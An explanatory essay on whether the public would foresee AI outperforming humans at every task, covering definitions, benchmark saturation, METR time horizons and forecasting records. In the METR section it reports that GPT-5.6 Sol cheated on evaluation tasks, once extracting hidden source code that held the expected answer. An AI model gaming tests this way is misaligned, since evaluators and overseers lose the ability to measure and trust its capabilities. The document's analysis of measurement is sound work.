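# Would the public know in advance that AI was about to outperform humans at every task?

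## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things people use their minds for, such as translating, diagnosing, planning and proving theorems. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build a system that does all of these things at least as well as people do. That goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without a settled meaning. The Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick noted in his 2024 essay *Superhuman?* that it can mean anything from a godlike machine to one that merely does any task better than a human. If somebody builds a machine that does every task better than any human, most people might have expected it, might find out afterwards, or might dispute it for years. Which of these is most likely depends on evidence about tests, companies and public opinion, and on what "every task" and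 "the public would know" mean.

A model is the trained program inside an AI product. ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-4 is one of the models that have run inside it. Developers adjust a very large set of numbers inside a model until it handles their training examples well, rather than writing out its behaviour as rules, and then give it new requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, released or not. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with each other and with people. Mollick's example is MMLU, a hard quiz on many subjects, on which non-specialists score about 35% and experts score about 90% in their own fields.

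Uneven capability, which many writers call jaggedness, means that a model exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the example of 2024 models that solved complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

### Every task, and better than anyone

A usable wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on its first survey, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the state in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire for the next survey (AI Impacts, 2022) has the same wording and two instructions. Respondents should ignore any aspect of a task in which being human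 is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and should "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Superiority on every task is a slightly different condition. It is met when an AI system can do each task better than any human, regardless of price and whether or not anyone uses it for that task. A robot that operated better than every living surgeon but cost ten times a surgeon's fee would count towards superiority but not towards HLMI. But superiority is harder to meet in one respect, because the comparison is with the best human rather than with workers in general.

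The surveys also define feasibility loosely. For the single tasks that AI Impacts asks about, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that "feasible" means one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task in under a year if it chose to. A task can therefore become feasible before any machine does it, when there is nothing for anyone to see, whereas a system must exist before it can outperform humans at every task.

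AI can outperform humans at a task without anyone putting it to work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts about AI, makes the same distinction. It warns its panel that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from tasks it is able to do, in an instruction reproduced in the critical essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria for AGI, leaves out deployment for similar reasons. This reasoning seems right. Use is evidence of ability, but not very reliable evidence, because a legislature can forbid a machine surgeon that outperforms every human surgeon, and a company can replace its call centre staff with a system that is worse but much cheaper.

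"Every task" includes physical work, such as rewiring a house, lifting a patient or folding laundry. Many definitions of AGI exclude such work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated individual on cognitive abilities alone, deliberately leaves out motor skills, and does not claim to predict automation directly. *Defining AI Agents* holds that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for generality. So a claim that AGI has arrived, like those several people made in 2026, could be true by its own definition even if AI were still far from outperforming humans at every task.

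Specialists also interpret "every task" differently. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asks others the same about every occupation. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation, so the answers should be close. But Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that in the December 2024 round, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years.

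Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds but do not know its cause. They suggest that respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or may take "automation" to mean adoption despite the instruction. In the essay *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee adds that a "task" may sound narrow and well specified, whereas a job includes responsibilities too vague to write down. The writer also allows that respondents may simply be inconsistent, since researchers place HLMI about twenty years later when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matches a given probability.

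Researchers may be imagining different things even with a written definition in front of them. Careless drafting is probably not to blame, since AI Impacts tested its questions on people who explained aloud what they thought the questions meant, according to its *FAQ* on methods. Members of the public without a written definition are unlikely to agree more closely on the meaning.

### What would make it obvious

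A fact like this is obvious to the public when the evidence is public, specialists read it correctly, most people believe the conclusion, and it is common knowledge that they do.

The evidence may not be public. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. One of the most common worries was that AI would speed up its own development out of public view. If the system that outperforms people at the last remaining task runs only on its developer's computers, a citizen could read everything published and still be wrong about how close AI is to outperforming people at every task.

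Specialists can also misread public information. In the same interviews, Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI against the range of human cognitive abilities, starts from the premise that it is hard to tell how far current systems are from matching them. When specialists disagree on a matter of fact, some of them are wrong, and a layperson has little basis for choosing between them.

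Agreement among specialists is neither necessary nor sufficient for most of the public to believe something. To count as knowledge, the public's belief also has to depend on the evidence. Someone who has thought since childhood that computers outdo people at everything will be right on the day AI passes the last task, but they would have thought the same if AI had stalled.

Common knowledge is stronger than a belief that everyone shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late. Each student may think that she alone knows. Once one of them says it aloud, every student knows that the others know, and knows that the others know that she knows, and so on. A country would be in the same position as the class before anyone spoke if most adults privately thought that AI had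 overtaken them, but each expected the neighbours to laugh at the idea.

Knowing in advance requires more than prompt recognition. Suppose AI reaches superiority on every task on date *T*, and a stated group, such as most adults in a country, comes to believe that it has on date *B*. The recognition lag is *B* − *T*. A lag of one week would be very short, but it would not mean that the group had known in advance. The group must also have predicted *T* roughly correctly at some earlier date. A prediction of "some day" is too vague to qualify, and a prediction of "next year", repeated every year for thirty years, is right once by luck. How accurate the prediction must be depends on its use. A student about to begin a decade of medical training needs a better estimate than someone choosing a phone.

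The public could also foresee the event and still learn of it after a long lag. For example, people might correctly expect it in a certain year but, because the system was secret, not learn until three years later that it had happened.

### Ten tasks with invented dates

A small example shows why "every task" is so different from "most tasks". Suppose the world has only ten tasks, and AI passes the best human at each one in the year shown. The dates are invented and count from an arbitrary year 0.

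| Task | Year in which AI passes the best human (invented) |
|---|---|
| Translating a contract | 2 |
| Proving new theorems | 4 |
| Writing software | 5 |
| Diagnosing illness from records | 6 |
| Preparing a legal case | 8 |
| Planning scientific experiments | 9 |
| Managing a company | 11 |
| Driving in any weather | 12 |
| Rewiring an old house | 17 |
| Caring for a frail person at home | 23 |

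AI surpasses the best human at every task by the last of the ten dates, in year 23. It surpasses the best human at most tasks by the sixth date, in year 9, close to the median of 8.5. For the fourteen years in between, AI is better at most tasks but not all of them.

The later date depends only on the last task at which AI overtakes humans. If home care moved from year 23 to year 40, AI would outperform humans at every task seventeen years later, although nothing would have changed for translators, programmers or managers. Adding an eleventh task can only postpone the date or leave it unchanged, and the real world has far more than ten tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that because abilities do not arrive together, AGI has no clear finish line, and a system could threaten national security before it can fold clothes.

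The fourteen years could serve as a warning. By year 9, an observer has watched AI pass people at six tasks, one after another, and has some reason to expect the same of the other four, but doesn't know the later dates. The first six dates are on average 1.4 years apart, and at that pace AI would pass people at the tenth task between years 14 and 15. In year 15, AI still hasn't passed people at two of the tasks. The warning was right about the direction but more than eight years early, and people who remember the missed date may pay less attention to the next warning.

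During the same fourteen years, a sceptic can also argue the opposite. In year 20, they can correctly point out that no machine looks after a frail person as well as a good carer does, and conclude that AI is still inferior to people. But there is something people do better from year 1, when AI leads at nothing, until year 23, so that fact doesn't show how many tasks are left. Uneven capability makes the sceptic's case more persuasive than it should be, because AI's remaining failures may be at things any adult can do.

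The interval could also be short, because the later dates could fall closer together if AI takes over much of the research that improves AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. A threefold speed-up from year 9 onwards would cut the fourteen years in the example to less than five.

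### The main answers

One answer is that the change would be gradual and visible. AI overtakes people at one task after another, hundreds of millions of people use the products, and each success makes news. Work and prices change as well. On this view, nobody needs to understand a benchmark to notice the trend. Mollick's comparison of ten models in 2024 gives this some support, because MMLU scores correlated at 0.89 with ratings from ordinary users who had picked the better of two replies. AI would also take longer to master some tasks than others, so the public would probably live for years with machines that were better at most things, and the last step would then surprise few people.

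The other answer is that the public would underestimate AI until late. People judge AI by the product they last tried, which may be old or free, and they remember its mistakes. Companies may keep their best systems to themselves. Each time AI succeeds at something, people can decide that the task never required much intelligence, and those who do change their minds may keep quiet. Mollick adds that the standard of "any task better than a human" may blind people to the areas where AI is already ahead. On this view, denial is easiest during the years when AI outperforms humans at all but a few tasks, because skeptics can always name a true exception.

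People can also believe AI is more capable than it is. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, but a later re-examination, which Mollick describes, put it at about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th among people who passed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that in a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 5.9% answered that a superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, already exists. The sample is small, and the figure may reflect how respondents understood the word "superintelligence" more than what machines can do. If the public came to believe that AI outperformed humans at every task ten years before it did, they would not have foreseen the change, and they might be hard to convince a second time. The same person can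 also overrate AI as a lawyer and underrate it as a mathematician.

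## Whether tests would show that AI had passed humans on every task

One clear loss is enough to show that AI has not yet passed people at every task, but winning on tests is much weaker evidence that it has. Benchmarks cover a small and unusual part of what people do, and many of them treat human judgement as the right answer, so they cannot show when an AI's judgement is better.

### How researchers build a benchmark and how models exhaust it

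The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark went from launch to near-perfect scores within 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it set up a small game studio to make the benchmark. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that the games would test reasoning rather than acquired knowledge. They ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to check that players could not pass any level after the first by luck alone. Then they tried the games on people and kept the ones people could solve.

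The designers also had to decide what counts as a human score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles, played the games before launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, up to 100%. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person takes 10 scores 25%.

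The score depends heavily on which person the AI is compared with. At launch, that was the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas ARC Prize's analysis in September used the median player among those who finished the level. If that change raised the human's action count, *h*, from 10 to 15, an AI that took 20 actions would score 56% instead of 25%. Neither comparison uses the best human. And because the score is capped at 100%, an AI that needs a tenth of the human's actions gets no more credit than one that needs the same number.

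Finally, the designers hide most of the tasks, since a model trained on them could memorize the answers. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI system for such games, 25 games are public, ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games for its own tests, and it reserves another 55 for a competition.

The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, and the April revision of ARC Prize's paper put it at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a jump in July, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a perfect score in November.

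| Date in 2026 | Model | Best ARC-AGI-3 score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as revised in April) | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | With OpenAI's own memory features |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Possibly with the developer's own features |

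A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that sends it each screen of a game and carries its moves back. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it writes down. Two OpenAI features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI recalls being puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing mathematical problems, did so badly at these games. With both features on, the model scored 38.3% instead of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

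A low score may show only that the testers used the wrong harness. News outlets can also make progress look faster than it was by mixing harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for about two months.

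ARC-AGI-3 is now close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too near the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Smaller models score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%.

These results do suggest that AI has passed ordinary people at this kind of game. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, whereas ARC Prize paid people $13 to $18 per game. At that price, Astra's wins would not count towards HLMI, which has to be cheaper than human labour.

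### Faulty questions

AI also went from failing almost all of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, to solving almost all of them in little more than a year. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page from launch day, gives 6.25%, which would be three problems out of 48. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. LLM Reference, a site that compiles Epoch's data, lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that began on September 29.

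GPT-5.4 Pro's results on FrontierMath don't suggest that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage, even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. The model solved 11 of the 20 problems that Epoch had kept from OpenAI, and only 7 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

Errors in the problems themselves were more serious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes two faulty problems in January 2026. In June, Epoch replaced the set with a corrected version of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. Such errors can lower scores. If a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores only 80%. Astra's 97.6% is a score on the corrected set, so part of the rise from 38% may come from the corrections.

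Faulty problems may have held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its repair passes tests that it cannot see. In a review of a forecasting survey, Epoch AI put the best score at the end of 2025 at 80.9%. It doubted that faulty problems were holding the score down, because other analyses had suggested an error rate of only 5 to 10%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

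The audit found defects in 82 problems, about 16% of the set. A programmer who never made a mistake might therefore have scored about 84%, only three points above the best model's 80.9%. Defects in the test mostly explain why AI still seemed to fail at a fifth of such work. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make their scores too high, so it is hard to say what the true figure was.

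### Measuring ability by the length of the task

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests frontier models, uses a scale without a fixed maximum. It collects software tasks, works out how long each one takes a skilled person, and records whether a model succeeds. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simple form, the chance that the model completes a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

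where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *H* the formula gives one half. For example, a model that completes 90% of 15-minute tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of two hours, since two hours is eight times 15 minutes and 16 hours is eight times two hours. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is the time a person would need, and says nothing about how long the model itself runs.

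The method works only if the collection contains tasks that the model fails. By May 2026 there were too few. METR's chart *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so one extra success raises the pass rate on them by 20 percentage points, and the data give little information about where the curve crosses 50%. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to write them and find out how many days or weeks a skilled person needs for each.

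OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised another difficulty, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three values:

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
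| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The lowest value is about a day and a half of skilled work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calculates that the highest is nearly seven working weeks. There is a case for each rule, because a model that steals the answer may or may not have been able to do the task itself. METR regards none of the three numbers as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared with it to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. So by the middle of 2026, one of the most cited measures of AI progress was no longer enough, without outside evidence, to establish how capable a leading model was.

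### How many wins would prove "every"

Suppose these problems disappeared and researchers had a perfect test, which compared AI with the best human at each of *n* tasks drawn at random from everything people do. Even if AI won every comparison, it could still lose at tasks that were not drawn.

If AI would lose at a share *q* of all tasks, the chance that it wins *n* random ones in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

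(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If AI won on all 228 tasks in a collection the size of METR's, the upper bound on the share of tasks at which people are still better would be about 1.3%. In a world with 20,000 distinct tasks, people could still be better at as many as 260. In the previous section's invented list of ten tasks, a single task delayed superiority by six years.

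If humans still outperformed AI at just one of 20,000 tasks, researchers would have to test 19,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. In practice, then, they could show that AI had passed humans on every task only by testing nearly all of them, or by having a good theoretical reason to think that a system that does some tasks can do the rest.

Real benchmarks are also far from random samples, because their designers favour tasks that fit on a computer, finish in a limited time and have an answer somebody can check. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests based on paid digital work and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They concluded that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. In its review, Epoch similarly noted that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills,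 give quick feedback and seldom run in parallel, while real research involves millions of lines of code.

The 3/*n* rule does not correct for this. If AI loses at 100 out of 1,000 kinds of task, and all 100 need hands or months of contact with a client, a benchmark that draws only on the other 900 will show AI winning every time, whether it has 50 tasks or 50,000. The bound shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but it applies only to those 900 kinds of task.

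Developers can also train for the kind of task a benchmark contains, even when they never see the hidden questions. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one puzzle, a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's standard number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes similar but weaker evidence for ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5, developed after the format became public, improved much less on a private set of puzzle games called Witness than it did on ARC-AGI-3. When one of the Witness games combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor. It may have learned this type of game better than it learned to handle new situations, though one small private test isn't enough to show that.

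### Scoring something better than the people who set the test

David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that many tests would fail exactly when AI became much better than the top humans. His main example is chess. If grandmasters had started grading programs' moves in 1970, their grades would have ranked the programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because grandmasters did not always prefer the winning moves and would have marked programs down for strong moves that the grandmasters didn't understand.

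Medical tests can also fail to show that an AI is better than doctors if doctors' judgments serve as the answer key. Suppose a panel of doctors labels 100 scans and gets 95 right. Scored against those labels, an AI that reads every scan correctly gets 95%, while one that matches all the panel's labels, including the five mistakes, gets 100%. Anyone who trusted the scores would buy the worse system. Manheim thinks treatment is harder still to test, because doctors would reject a better prescription if it looked wrong to them, and nobody would then find out that it was better.

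His argument doesn't apply where something other than human opinion decides the result. Chess programs play each other, and the results rank them far above any grandmaster. A computer can check a mathematical proof that no person has found. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Because the problems were open, any score above zero goes beyond what mathematicians had managed by then. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, with a budget of $300 per problem, so the benchmark can still measure a lot of further progress.

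Measured outcomes can also show, at least in part, whether AI has passed humans. Manheim accepts that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, and judging this doesn't take an expert. He adds that these cars obey speed limits, so their record cannot show whether they would also be safe at speeds no human could handle. With cancer, the outcome arrives late. If the AI flags a tumour that doctors can't see, the patient may be diagnosed a year later, and somebody then has to go back and compare the diagnosis with what the AI found. In such cases tests could reveal that AI was ahead, but only after a recognition lag at least as long as the disease takes to show itself.

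Manheim's argument is weaker for work that is easier to judge than to do. Many people who can't design a building can tell which of two designs they would rather live in. But judging well can take skill. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human judges with an AI judge in a test of freelance work. Human judges accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the AI judge accepted 17.9%. One architectural picture looked good because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model behind it was crude. A judge had to open the file in the right program to notice this. If AI work becomes too complicated for people to inspect and AI judges remain this lenient, neither people nor AI judges will score it reliably.

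Manheim is therefore right about many tasks, including much of medicine, management and teaching, unless someone measures results over months or years. Measuring them takes money and permission to follow advice that experts think is bad.

### Paid work and physical work

The test of freelance work, the Remote Labor Index (RLI), is one of the better places to look for what AI still can't do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected real projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as a ring design, an animated advertisement and a floor plan. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists 240 projects, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. Trained judges compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

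When the index came out, the best AI system passed 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The failures are often obvious to anyone. In Scale AI's analysis of the early results, 45.6% of the failed projects had poor quality, some of it "child-like", and 35.7% were incomplete. All the listed scores belong to models older than GPT-6 Astra, so 15.8% probably understates what the best model could do by late 2026. The same Fable generation of models had reached about 20% on ARC-AGI-3 by July, and four months later the top score was 100%. Scores on freelance work may not follow the same path, but a low score now is poor evidence that scores will still be low a few months later.

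The index also shows a limit of METR's approach. On these projects, models are no less likely to succeed when the work takes humans longer. The models still fail to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A long time horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do every shorter task in other fields.

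Other tests cover professional office work. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval, but OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra would score well or badly on GDPval, which measures professional work more directly than grid games do.

None of these benchmarks tests physical work. RLI excludes it by design, along with direct contact with clients and anything whose results take a long time to judge. A model could get full marks on every benchmark in this section without anyone learning whether it can rewire an old house or care for a frail person at home, the last two items on the invented list. Testing those tasks would require a robot, a building or a willing patient, and many repetitions. Driving is an exception because companies already run self-driving cars on public roads, where accidents leave a record. Most manual jobs have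 no such record, so people would notice the remaining gaps more readily in everyday experience than in a published score.

### Whether fast saturation is warning enough

A defender of tests can accept nearly all of this and still say that the public has had a clear warning, because people can see that AI keeps beating the hardest available tests without having a perfect measure of "every task". ARC Prize publishes its scores, and the best one on its standard harness doubled in the six weeks before Astra's release. People outside the laboratories noticed. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the technology writer Alberto observed in July that the previous GPT model had scored 0.43% only three months before Sol's 7.8%, and that the trend pointed to saturation by the end of the year. Scores did reach saturation, at least with the developers' own features.

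These scores are good evidence that AI progress is visible. Anyone who followed them would have learned that "AI can't do this" often stays true for less than a year, and would have had reason to expect the same of many untested tasks.

The public could not have learned from benchmarks how many tasks were left. Benchmark designers look for things that current models fail at, because a test that every model passes is useless. ARC Prize says its benchmark series has to change as AI improves, and said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating it would not prove AGI. Scores on a new benchmark therefore tend to start near zero and climb, and they would do so whether people were still ahead at ten kinds of task or ten thousand. A run of saturated benchmarks is stronger evidence that AI is improving quickly than that it is close to outperforming humans at every task.

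RLI is more useful for judging how close AI is to passing humans, because its makers collected work that clients had paid for instead of searching for AI's weaknesses. A rise from 15.8% to 60% would mean that AI could do most of this kind of work, and people would have time to notice the rise. The last few points would be harder to interpret. Scale AI reports that its judges agree on 94.4% of decisions, so a score of 96% could mean that AI still fails at some projects, or only that the judges do not always recognise good work.

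## How well experts and the public have forecast AI progress

A test measures what AI can do at the time of the test, but the public also needs a roughly correct forecast that people believe to know what is coming. Specialists have made enough dated predictions about AI to compare with what happened. They mostly expected too little progress on test scores, and the public expected even less, but people expected too much on some other questions.

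### Go

For decades the board game Go was the standard example of something computers did badly. In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before one beat humans at Go. Go programmers expected it sooner, but still later than it happened. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional in 2014 with a four-stone head start. Coulom guessed in *Wired* that May that a program would need about ten more years to win without one.

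Seventeen months later, in October 2015, AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil in a private match. DeepMind announced the result in a paper in *Nature* on January 27, 2016, 110 days after the last game. Until then, someone who had read everything in print about computer Go would have believed that no program had beaten a professional on equal terms.

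DeepMind had by then challenged Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. This was reasonable, because he could study AlphaGo's games against Fan, and it had not played well enough in them to beat him. But AlphaGo had kept training in the months since those games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee 4–1.

At the end of December 2016, an unknown player began winning game after game on Asian Go servers, mostly under the name "Master". Its opponents included many of the best players in the world. They suspected it was a program because no human plays ten games a day at that level, and the Chinese champion Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to anyone who beat it. After Master had won 60 games, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo.

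| Event | Date | Who knew at the time | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 | October 5–9, 2015 | DeepMind, Fan and a few witnesses | January 27, 2016 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | March 9–15, 2016 | Everyone who watched | At once |
| "Master" wins 60 online games | December 29, 2016 to January 4, 2017 | DeepMind; opponents had suspicions | January 4, 2017 |

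Only AlphaGo's first result stayed hidden for long. Once it played in public, people recognized its results almost immediately, because anyone can see who won a game of Go. Forecasting the results was much harder. Lee Sedol was among the people best able to judge the published games, but his forecast only weeks before his match against AlphaGo was wrong because the program had changed since the games he studied.

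### The 2022 tournament

People remember Go partly because the experts were so badly wrong, so it may give too poor an impression of expert forecasts in general. A fairer test is to collect many forecasts before anyone knows the answers, and then score all of them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds.

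By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
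| Score reached on MMLU (the quiz on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability for something that happens isn't always a mistake. Someone who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events should expect one of them to occur. But all four of these outcomes occurred, and all four suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. General improvements in language models probably explain most of them, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. The experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still thought each one more likely not to happen.

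The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. So a general habit of doubting new technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

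Over the 38 questions, two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but no better than extending the trend. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

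These scores don't show whom to trust about the more distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. One of the open questions is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

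### Experts and the public on the same questions

The tournament included few ordinary members of the public, and most of its AI questions were written before the chatbot boom. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute began in June 2025, puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and the public roughly every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the second round, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Most of the public participants had taken part in earlier studies, so they may be more attentive than the general public.

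Murphy and colleagues compared the public with the experts on 68 forecasts. The public expected less progress in 71% of them and more in 21%. In the other 9%, the difference was not statistically significant. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read yearly survey of the field, repeats these figures but wrongly describes the 71% as a share of the forecasts on which the two groups differed. That share is actually about 77%. The report also greatly overstates the gap in one of its highlights, which says experts expect AI to assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030, compared with the public's 10%. The panel's actual figure for experts is 18%.

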